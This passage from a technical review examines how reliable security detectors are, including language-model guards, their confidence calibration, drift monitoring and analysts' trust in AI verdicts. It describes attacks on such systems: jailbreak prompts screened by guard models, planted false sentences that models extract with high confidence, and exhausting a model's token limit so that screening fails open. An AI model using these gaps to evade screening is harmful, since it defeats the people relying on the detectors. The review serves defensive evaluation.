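If the two terms in brackets are each 0.1% and η is 5%, the middle part of the limit is 4%. The limit also includes the new part of λ, which the operator cannot measure.

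Security features rarely follow the distributions in the table. A malware detector may combine file sizes, header fields and thousands of strongly related indicators. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is difficult to remove the assumptions about training inputs. The researchers convert any batch test that works for all training distributions into a method for single events. If the test rejects a batch, it can tell old batches from new ones. Swapping the events one at a time turns this into a weak test for single events, and combining many weak tests identifies regions that contain almost only new inputs.

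The two tasks are therefore about equally hard. For linear detectors, both are at least as hard as a learning problem for which Klivans and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm in May 2026. They avoid this problem by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before deployment. That may be difficult for malware, since the chosen feature values may not match any real program that an expert could examine.

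### When the same features change meaning

The guarantees are strongest when the features contain everything that determines the label. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, which American law defines by their content. In such cases, the limit on errors holds even if an attacker knows the classifier and chooses every new input. Conformal guarantees, by contrast, require old and new events to be exchangeable.

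Threat detectors often have incomplete information. Flow statistics leave out the packets' contents, so data theft and a legitimate backup may produce the same values. When they do, no rule based on those statistics can label every event correctly, and λ can rise even if the inputs do not change.

Labeling a few events can help a great deal when the detector is uncertain because the events are unfamiliar. In the two-worlds example, an operator could check 150 randomly chosen events from the 20,000 on which the detector abstained. In world B, the first check would find an attack. If all 150 were benign, the operator could say with 95% confidence that at most 2% of the unfamiliar events, or 400 a day, were attacks. A random sample of 150 events from all traffic would include only about three of these unfamiliar events.

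When familiar features change meaning, the detector cannot identify which inputs need checking, so the operator has to audit ordinary-looking traffic as well. An adaptive attacker can search for inputs on which both the detector's verdict and its self-assessment are wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, entire ensembles confidently passed altered Android apps as benign.

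## Language models as detectors

Many newer detectors are language models, which read an email, a prompt or an incident report and write their verdict as text. An ordinary classifier calculates a score for every event, but a written verdict such as "phishing" has no score attached, so developers have to get one another way. An attacker may have written part of the text the model reads, which can affect both the verdict and the score.

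### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a raw output, z, for every possible next token and converts these outputs into probabilities. If the model has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", a developer can compare just those two tokens:

P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

The developer can calculate the confidence of a longer answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Eight tokens with a probability of 0.98 each give a confidence of 0.85, so longer names tend to get lower confidence than shorter ones.

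The second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The third is to run the same prompt several times with some randomness and use the share of matching answers as the confidence, so four matching answers out of five give 0.8. This resembles an ensemble, except that every answer comes from the same model. If the model makes the same mistake every time, that mistake gets a confidence of 1. In the fourth method, a second model reads the event and the verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right.

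Teams that reach a model only through a company's interface often can't get token probabilities. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three commercial models and could get token probabilities only from GPT-4o. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, report that the OpenAI, Claude and Amazon Bedrock interfaces do not return them. The other three methods work with text alone, but each extra sample requires another run, and using a second model requires permission to share the data with it.

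### What a stated percentage is worth

Models tend to state the same few confidence percentages. When Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. This leaves few thresholds for withholding low-confidence answers. Withholding 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but reaching 98% required the next threshold, which withheld 39.7%.

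Token probabilities can fill these gaps. If the first digit of the percentage is 9 with probability 0.8 and 7 with probability 0.2, it contributes the weighted average of 90 and 70, which is 86, instead of 90. With this correction, the model produced at least 630 different values on each dataset, and withholding only 28.1% of the answers was enough to reach 98% accuracy.

The confidence percentages that language models state also change too little with the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, they stated 34.2% when the true probability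 was 9.6%. If detectors behave the same way, their stated confidence will be most inflated on the attacks that are hardest for them to recognise.

A model can also offer a guess when it should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often leading models do this on factual questions, but a model may guess at a different rate when judging emails or files.

Repeated sampling works better than a stated percentage on some tasks and worse on others. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 17 sets of academic questions, using three models that write out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

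| Method | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement between runs with the stated percentages worked better with two runs than either signal alone did with eight. Two answers can only match or differ, and the stated percentages help to rank the answers within each of those groups.

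### Reading threat reports

Security teams use language models to extract facts from threat reports, which describe who attacked whom and how. Earlier studies claimed high accuracy, but Mezzi and colleagues found that those studies had tested sentences or short paragraphs of 18 to 106 words. Mezzi's team tested GPT-4o on 350 full reports, averaging 3,009 words, and used the model's token probabilities to calculate its confidence in each extracted fact. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

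| Fact extracted | Instructions only | With worked examples | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Name of the hacking group | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Attack technique | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Adding examples to the prompt made calibration worse for all four kinds of fact, and extra training helped only with vulnerabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show the direction of an error, so it cannot by itself support Mezzi and colleagues' description of the model as overconfident. When the prompt contained only instructions, 87% of the group names were right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.13 of the ECE of 0.16. The model must also have been underconfident about some names, perhaps because multiplying token probabilities lowers the confidence assigned to long names.

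Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested newer models on the same collection, counting 354 campaigns in 315 reports. The study focused on two inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and used the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol for comparison. The service Qian used removed token probabilities, so the study relied on stated percentages and on agreement among five repeated runs.

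The two inexpensive models found 81% to 99% of the facts on the reference list, but only 3% to 34% of the facts they reported were on it. Their stated confidence averaged over 80%, so their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53 to 0.94. The more expensive model's ECE was no better, at 0.63 to 0.94.

These figures depend partly on the scoring. The reference list includes only the main facts of each campaign, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, while GLM listed about 15. Most of the extra ones were in the reports, but as background, such as vulnerabilities from an earlier attack. Qian had other language models classify a sample of the extracted facts and estimates that 65.6% were background, 19.9% were relevant but missing from the reference list, and 1.2% had no support in the text. He presents these as shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100% only if the roughly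 13% of facts that match the reference list are included. About three quarters of the actual false positives were therefore background that the models mistook for part of the attack, and very few were invented.

### Confidence that ranks but does not verify

Qian then ranked the extracted facts by confidence and checked whether the top 30% were more accurate than the whole set. The table shows the gain in precision, in percentage points. Before the experiment, he had set a gain of 10 points as the standard for a useful ranking.

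| Model and fact | Stated confidence | Agreement among five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hacking groups | 4.2 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek, vulnerabilities | 6.3 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek, techniques | 6.6 | 15.3 |
| GLM, hacking groups | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| GLM, vulnerabilities | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| GLM, techniques | 7.6 | 15.7 |

Agreement met the standard in all six rows, and stated confidence met it in two. Agreement takes five more runs over every section of a report, although Qian describes it as requiring nothing extra.

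A useful ranking can still put many wrong answers near the top. By the reference list, 5% to 6% of the vulnerabilities the models reported were correct, compared with 17% to 19% of those with the highest agreement. An analyst who started with that group would find correct answers about three times as fast, but more than 80% of the answers in it would still be wrong. In the ranking of hacking groups, 11 of the first 13 answers were wrong.

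Qian tested whether confidence responds to the truth by inserting one false sentence at a time into reports on 45 targets. The false sentences matched the reports' style.

| Inserted sentence | Result | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers used an invented vulnerability | Model reports it | 95.6% | 100% |
| An invented organisation was responsible | Model accepts it | 73.3% | 95.6% |
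| An invented vulnerability appears, marked as unrelated | Model links it to the attack | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| The report withdraws the real vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

The models' stated confidence in the invented facts averaged 98.0% and 85.6%, about the same as for the real ones. Agreement among runs was also no lower for the invented facts. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol.

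The result in the first row is understandable, because the models' task was to extract the claims in a report, and a careful human reader with no other source might also have accepted a plain statement about a vulnerability. The third row shows a clearer mistake, because the sentence itself stated that the vulnerability was unrelated. The first row still matters to anyone who treats high confidence as evidence that a claim is true.

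Qian concludes that confidence ranks answers but does not verify them. Agreement shows how consistently a text leads the model to the same answer. In honest reports, the main facts of an attack tend to be clearer than the background, so consistent answers are more often right. But a clear false statement also produces consistent answers. Checking whether a statement is true requires information from outside the report, such as a vulnerability database or the victim's own logs.

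The ranking also transferred to new data better than any fixed threshold. On 30 reports from 2022 to 2025, the top-ranked 30% were again more accurate than the rest, but Qian had to reset the thresholds for the new collection.

### A decision model and three language models on phishing

TypeSafe AI sells Jev, the decision model from earlier experiments, as an alternative to general language models. The company says it returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared Jev with three language models on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. The language models output their confidence as text.

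| | Jev 1.13 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 78.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| ECE | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.218 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.201 | 0.232 |
| Cost per 1,000 emails | $0.015 | $0.093 | $0.032 | $0.102 |

Jev had the best result in every row, but it was only very slightly better calibrated than Nemotron. Malik and colleagues ran each model only once and say that the order could change in repeated trials. Gemini cost about twice as much as Jev. Malik and colleagues cite an informal comparison by another company that had put the difference at ten to twenty times.

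None of the four would be safe to use on its own. Jev caught 98% of the phishing emails, but its precision of 71.4% means it also flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, or 38%. At that rate, a hospital with 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 3,800 false alarms. An ECE of 0.159 on emails that are half phishing is also weak evidence of calibration in a real mailbox, where phishing is much rarer.

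The test was also unusual because the models never saw the text of the emails. They received each email's sender, subject line, length, number of spelling mistakes, and urgency score, and whether it contained links or attachments. Malik and colleagues could not find out how the dataset's author had labeled the emails.

### Classifiers that screen prompts

Guard models are language models trained to classify chatbot prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets, calculating confidence from the probabilities of the two label tokens. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 0.114. Several of the guard models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

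Calibration varied widely around these averages. The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.09 on one collection of prompts and 0.681 on another. Its calibration also depended on which chatbot it was checking. On replies to jailbreak prompts, its ECE was 0.105 when the replies came from Llama 2 and 0.494 when they came from Solar. Its developers had trained it on replies from Llama models, so its confidence may become less reliable when an operator switches to another chatbot.

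On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.349. Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign that an accurate guard's confidence can be unreliable. An F1 of 0.928 means at least 87% of the verdicts were right. If the ECE describes the same predictions, overconfidence can explain at most 0.13 of it, so most of it came from WildGuard having too little confidence in its correct verdicts.

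Recalibration helped only a little. Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on one small collection and applied it to the others, which lowered the average ECE of any guard by at most 0.033. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It divides the probability of each label by the probability the guard gives that label when the input is blank, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a guard gives a blank input a 0.9 probability of being safe, and gives a real prompt 0.8. The calculation is

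safe: 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89

unsafe: 0.2 / 0.1 = 2

P(unsafe) = 2 / 2.89 = 0.69

The prompt now counts as unsafe because it looks much more suspicious than a blank one. This method improved average calibration for five of the six guards that screened prompts, but worsened it for seven of the nine that screened replies.

Some newer guards are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard. It also finds that Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in its comparison, has less reliable confidence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a guard that outputs only a label from 0.043 to 0.015.

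The same study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 1%, the guard kept only about 10% of its recall. The reasoning has probably settled the verdict before the guard writes it, so the token probability no longer reflects any doubt.

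A threshold can also stop working when the format of the input changes. *UniGuard* (2026) tuned a confidence threshold on development data and applied it to unfamiliar kinds of input, such as the actions of AI agents. Without special calibration training, the guard scored well on the cases it decided itself, but it would have passed most cases to a person or a stronger model.

### Using a second model as a judge

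Privacy rules may stop a company's staff from reading the prompts a guard screens but allow another model to process them. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained or prompted models to predict whether a guard's verdicts were right. They used 13 public datasets and tested each of these models on a dataset it had not learned from.

The most accurate judges used GPT-5.4, prompted with ten labelled examples. A judge that always trusted the guard Granite Guardian would have been right 58% of the time, and the best GPT-5.4 judge was right 84% of the time. For two stronger guards, the same comparison gave 68% versus 79% for one and 69% versus 83% for the other.

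With only two labels, however, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as choosing the other label. Reversing every Granite Guardian verdict that the judge rejected would therefore produce a detector with 84% accuracy. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better than the guards at recognising harmful prompts, so it does not prove that the judge has special insight into their weaknesses. The judge can also make the same mistakes as a guard.

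The interface to GPT-5.4 returned no token probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues tested ranking and calibration on smaller judges. The best judge lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from between 0.33 and 0.44 to between 0.17 and 0.22. If the operator accepted an error rate of 15%, the guards could decide 37.5% to 52% of cases. As in the threat reports, confidence was less useful for estimating overall accuracy than for ranking cases. The lowest ECE was 0.206, and Faulkner and colleagues advise against using the judges' probabilities to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

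### Monitoring safety classifiers

An operator can also watch a guard's scores for changes over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the old and new score distributions.

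In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came after an average of about 40 new prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

These were large, artificial changes, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Leong states that the experiment measures changes in the scores, not losses of accuracy. In one of the five collections, the software cut long prompts after 1,000 characters. This removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts, so the monitor was detecting the harmless text around it. In a simulation with smaller changes, the monitor detected the new prompts in 80% of runs only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. In the running example, attacks make up only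 0.01% of events.

False alarms occurred in 2% to 10% of streams when all the harmless prompts came from one source. With a more realistic mixture of harmless traffic, the rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong reset the threshold using similar traffic.

After an alarm, the system applied weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. This was meant to repair the label sets, but it had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. The program that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave all 300 old examples the minimum weight of 0.1, which has the same effect as not weighting them.

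The usual check for bad weights would have missed this failure. It calculates the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With 300 weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is 30² / 3 = 300, the highest possible value. A low value indicates that a few examples dominate the result, as in Li's experiments with network traffic, but here the highest value meant that the reweighting had stopped working.

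Compressing each prompt's learned representation to 32 numbers made the old and new prompts harder to separate. On the jailbreak collection, label-set coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, close to the target of 90%. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both. Leong measured this improvement on only one type of change. In addition, the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a change that weighted conformal prediction is not designed to handle.

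### Empty replies recorded as scores

A language model can also fail to produce a verdict. Models that reason before answering use tokens to do it, and operators often limit tokens to save time and money. If the model reaches the limit before answering, it returns an empty reply. Leong found that software may then record a default score as though the model had produced it.

With output limited to 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. For half of o3's replies to be valid, the limit had to be 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 for a set of harmful prompts with extra text attached. It is unclear whether the harmful content or the extra length caused the increase. A limit that works in tests on short, harmless prompts may therefore be too low for the harmful prompts a detector is meant to catch.

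If the default score for a missing answer is zero, the detector passes every prompt it failed to judge, and its false positive rate looks very low. If the default is 0.5, a missing answer looks the same as real uncertainty. Malik and colleagues used 0.5 in their phishing study whenever their software could not read a stated confidence. If the limit was too low from the start, a stream monitor may not detect either problem, because its reference window will contain the same default scores.

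Content filters can also cause missing replies. In one of Qian's additional experiments, a provider's filter blocked reports on 15 campaigns, apparently because descriptions of real attacks resembled forbidden material. An operator can detect all these failures without labels by recording each missing or unreadable reply as a failure. The operator can then count these replies separately and send the affected events to another detector or a person.

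## Reporting reliability and acting on it

Audits, monitor alarms, label-free estimates and counts of missing verdicts each describe a different part of a detector's reliability. An operator who merges them into one health score can no longer tell which figures came from labels and which from assumptions.

### What a reliability report contains

For each figure, a reliability report should state what was estimated, the events and period covered, the uncertainty interval and the assumptions behind the estimate. It should also give the date of the last check against labels, since the traffic may have changed after that, and list the failures its methods cannot detect.

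The sample below uses invented figures and covers 30 days of the running example, in which analysts can check 80 events a day. They checked 600 randomly chosen alerts, of which 50 were real attacks, and 1,800 randomly chosen events that the detector had passed, none of which were attacks. Victims separately reported four missed attacks a day.

| Item | Illustrative report, 1–30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
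| Events covered | 30 million events from the main office, excluding staff working remotely |
| Precision | 8.3% (95% interval: 6.4% to 10.8%) |
| False positive rate | 0.100% (95% interval: 0.097% to 0.102%) |
| Missed attacks | At least 4 a day from victims' reports, at most about 1,700 a day (95% limit) |
| Recall | Between 4% and 97% |
| Assumptions | Analysts picked events at random and can recognise an attack |
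| Last labelled check | 30 November 2026 |
| Monitoring without labels | No alarm, but changes affecting under 2% of events would rarely cause one |
| Missing verdicts | 212 events, all sent to a second detector |
| Failures not covered | Attacks that analysts cannot recognise, rare attacks that resemble benign events, any change since the last check |

The analysts measured the false positive rate precisely but learned almost nothing about recall. The recall range combines two 95% intervals, so its confidence level could be as low as 90%. The operator could add a label-free estimate of recall, but it needs a separate line that states its assumptions, because the sampled checks could not confirm it.

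### Calibrated parts and uncalibrated wholes

An operator with several detectors may want to combine their outputs into one figure, but multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong result. Suppose two detectors each correctly give an event a 0.5 probability of being an attack, because half of all such events are attacks. Both probabilities are for the same claim, that the event is an attack, so the probability that the claim is true is still 0.5. Multiplying them would give 0.25.

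In general, if two statements have probabilities a and b, the probability that both are true can be anywhere in this range:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both true) ≤ min(a, b)

With a = b = 0.5, the range runs from 0 to 0.5, so the product can be wrong by 0.25 in either direction. Santillana proves that this is the worst case and concludes that the calibration errors of the parts put no useful limit on the error of the combination.

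Miss rates have the same problem. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks will get past both, or one a day in the running example. If the detectors share blind spots completely, ten a day will get past both.

Santillana's system therefore combines only yes-or-no decisions across its outputs, not probabilities. This avoids reporting a false probability, but the combined decision's error rate still depends on how much the mistakes overlap, so someone has to measure it.

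Multiplying two probabilities is valid when the second is conditional on the first event. VX-One estimates the probability that an event is at least mild in severity, then the probability that it is worse than mild given that it is at least mild. Even with valid multiplication, the calibration errors of the two estimates poorly predicted the error of their product. On the later CIC-IDS2017 traffic, the estimates had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.42 and 0.14, while their product had an ECE of 0.11.

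### From signals to operating states

An operator can decide in advance what evidence puts a detector in each state, so that nobody has to negotiate the response during an incident.

| State | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | A recent labelled check met the agreed limits, and every alarm has an explanation | Routine audits |
| Degraded | An alarm has no explanation, or the last labelled check is too old | Extra audits of the inputs that changed, no automatic blocking, a new threshold if labels support it |
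| Not dependable | Labelled checks show errors beyond the limit, or valid verdicts have stopped arriving | A fallback detector, then retraining and a new test |

The display should show a separate status for each quantity. In the sample report, precision may be normal, but recall is unverified because it could be anywhere between 4% and 97%. The whole display should not turn green just because precision is good.

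An unexplained alarm is enough to report the detector as "degraded" but not as "not dependable", because many alarms have harmless causes, such as the system update in Han and colleagues' power-grid trial. A lack of alarms is also a poor reason to return the status to "normal", because a monitor that adopts the changed traffic as its new reference will stop raising alarms even if nobody has repaired the detector.

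The right response depends on what failed. A new threshold can help if the detector still ranks attacks above benign events, as the phishing detectors in Hakim and colleagues' study mostly did. If the ranking has failed, the operator needs a different detector, preferably one that uses different information.

Hand-written rules may catch few attacks when used as a fallback. Santillana ran Suricata, a widely used rule-based engine, with 52,674 rules on the original network recordings behind CIC-IDS2017. Suricata identified between 0.2% and 2.2% of each day's attacks. An operator should measure how many attacks the fallback catches on recent traffic before relying on it.

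Retraining can also make a detector better at separating attacks from normal traffic without correcting its probabilities. Santillana continued training VX-One on labels from a day of denial-of-service attacks, then tested it on the next day's port scans. One or two passes through the labels raised the AUC from 0.56 to between 0.80 and 0.84, while four passes raised it to only 0.76. The ECE stayed at about 0.55. A retrained detector should therefore remain marked "degraded" until tests on new labels confirm both its error rates and its probabilities.

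### Failing open and failing closed

If a detector stops working and has no fallback, the system can pass everything (fail open) or block everything (fail closed). With the earlier costs of $10,000 for a miss and $500 for blocking a benign event, blocking everything is cheaper only when

base rate × $10,000 > (1 − base rate) × $500

Failing closed costs less than failing open only if the base rate of attacks is above 4.8%. In the running example, there are about 41,700 events an hour, of which about four are attacks. Failing open would cost roughly $42,000 an hour, and failing closed roughly $21 million.

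That average is misleading if attackers can cause the outage. If the system fails open, they can crash the detector, or exhaust a language model's token limit with a long prompt, and send the attack while nothing is screening it. If the system fails closed, they can shut down the business the same way.

Operators can reduce both risks by choosing the default separately for each type of action. They might hold new administrator accounts and changes to bank details, where a missed threat would be especially harmful, but let ordinary traffic through and store it for later screening.

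### CALIBURN's thresholds and how they fail

A system can fail open even while it meets its stated target. Youssef (2026), in *CALIBURN*, describes a network detector that derives its alerts from figures an operator can specify before deployment. It works in four steps:

1. A change detector estimates the probability that each flow begins a new pattern of traffic.
2. Isotonic regression, fitted on labelled flows, converts this into a probability of attack. The conversion is necessary because harmless events, such as a scheduled backup, also change the traffic.
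3. The operator derives a threshold either from the costs of misses and false positives or from a budget α, the highest acceptable false positive rate.
4. A further rule decides whether the flows above the threshold justify contacting somebody urgently.

For the budget, CALIBURN uses conformal risk control, which picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(benign validation flows flagged + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ α

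where n₀ is the number of benign validation flows. With 9,999 such flows and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. If past and future benign flows are exchangeable, the false positive rate will then be at most α on average.

The last step uses a burn rate, which is the rate at which flows cross the threshold divided by the rate that the operator's alert allowance permits. CALIBURN sends its most urgent alert only if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes, so a brief spike does not trigger it. With an allowance of 1,000 flows a day, this alert requires more than 600 crossings in an hour. An attacker who spread 100 malicious flows over a day would fall far short of triggering it.

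Youssef tested both kinds of threshold on three datasets, with a budget of 1% and a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false positive. The last column is calculated from the published rates, with a false positive counted as 1 and a miss as 10.

| Data | Attacks in test data | Threshold from | False positive rate | Recall | Cost per flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITNET-2020 | 6.5% | Budget | 0.15% | 85% | 0.10 |
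| LITNET-2020 | 6.5% | Costs | 0.6% | 92% | 0.06 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 25.3% | Budget | 0% | 0% | 2.53 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 25.3% | Costs | 99.9% | 100% | 0.75 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 67.6% | Budget | 0% | 0% | 6.76 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 67.6% | Costs | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |

CALIBURN did well on LITNET-2020, which comes from a real academic network, although another part of the paper gives its recall there as 45% at the same precision. On the other two datasets, the budget threshold produced no alerts, so the system met its budget with a false positive rate of zero but missed every attack.

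Ties at the top of the scale are a more likely cause of the lack of alerts than Youssef's explanation, which is that benign scores are concentrated below the possible thresholds. If 3% of benign flows share the highest score, any threshold at or below that score flags at least 3% of benign flows, so the detector can meet a 1% budget only by flagging nothing. On these two datasets, no threshold on the original scores could meet the budget either, which implies that roughly 1% or more of benign flows had the maximum score.

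The budget rule also fails if α is below 1/(n₀ + 1), because no threshold then satisfies it, even one that flags nothing. The experiments hardly tested how drift affects the guarantee, since Youssef interleaved traffic from different periods in two of the datasets before splitting them into training and test data.

The threshold derived from costs, 0.091, had the opposite problem. It flagged nearly everything on CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, because even the least suspicious flows generally had a higher probability than that. At the stated costs, flagging everything costs less than flagging nothing, but it requires no detector. Youssef suggests applying the same threshold to the uncalibrated scores in such settings. By the same calculation, that would cost 0.72 per flow on CIC-IDS2017, a slight improvement, and 4.95 on UNSW-NB15, about 15 times as much as flagging everything.

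Youssef recommends CALIBURN where attacks make up less than about 25% of traffic, but the budget threshold failed on CIC-IDS2017, where attacks made up 22% of traffic overall. Real attack rates are usually far lower than these. At the running example's rate of 100 attacks per million events, CALIBURN's error rates on LITNET-2020 would give a precision of about 5%, compared with 97.6% in the test.

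An operator can detect this kind of silence by regularly sending harmless copies of known attacks through the whole system and checking that alerts appear.

### How analysts respond to stated reliability

Few studies have tested how security analysts react to displayed confidence, as Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) note in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. Their results come from a simulation that assumes analysts shown uncalibrated confidence will escalate an alert only when that confidence is 0.7 or above, so the results cannot show whether real analysts behave this way.

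The best evidence comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft experiment on the company's own phishing agent. Bono assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, each of which judged queues of 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and Bono told them that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A control group worked without the agent, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order but didn't know the agent had ordered them.

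Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created these errors by swapping the verdicts and explanations.

| Type of email | Analysts with the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly cleared by the agent | 46% missed | 17% missed |
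| Harmless, wrongly flagged by the agent | 54% wrongly called malicious | 48% wrongly called malicious |
| Harmless, correctly cleared by the agent | 86% judged correctly | 65% judged correctly |

Analysts were still misled by the agent's errors even though they knew its error rate. The 95% figure was accurate for the queue, where 19 of the 20 cleared emails were harmless, but analysts could not use it to tell which email was harmful. Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent applies only to its "malicious" verdicts.

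Analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had cleared. Without review, all of those emails would have got through. This counts against Bono's further argument that analysts need not review cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent.

Analysts who audit a detector for missed attacks should not see its verdicts, because the experiment showed that seeing them makes analysts more likely to repeat the detector's mistakes. The analysts will also need a second opinion on any attacks they find. The control group called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, and at that rate, analysts auditing 1,800 harmless events would mistakenly report 630 attacks.

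*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared ways of presenting an AI system's recommendations, with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students as participants. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only a confidence display and 82% when they could also open a written explanation. These estimates are rough because each person judged only four alerts per display. No one judged alerts without aid, so the study does not show whether the confidence display alone helped. It measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust, which cannot show whether people trusted the system at the right times.

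Studies outside security operations suggest that people react to an AI's stated confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that clinicians diagnosing breast cancer agreed less with the AI and took longer when it displayed low confidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) used national security scenarios. Participants who had done best in practice rounds changed their answers about 20% of the time when the researchers described the AI as highly confident, compared with 16% when they described its confidence as low. Neither finding shows that people changed their minds in the right cases, and slower decisions would reduce the number of events a security team can review.

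### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their providers must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or requires providers to report an uncertainty interval around the accuracy they declare. Other articles require providers and users to monitor the systems in operation.

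Most threat detectors probably fall outside these rules. In critical infrastructure such as power and water supply, the Act covers AI used as a safety component. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. The draft's examples of such systems include AI that helps detect unauthorised access and AI that detects suspicious email addresses.

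This exclusion applies only to the infrastructure category. A detector that monitors employees for signs of data theft might still fall under the rules on managing workers. The status of security components inside products is less clear. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports an earlier reading that classed AI security components in internet-connected devices as high-risk.

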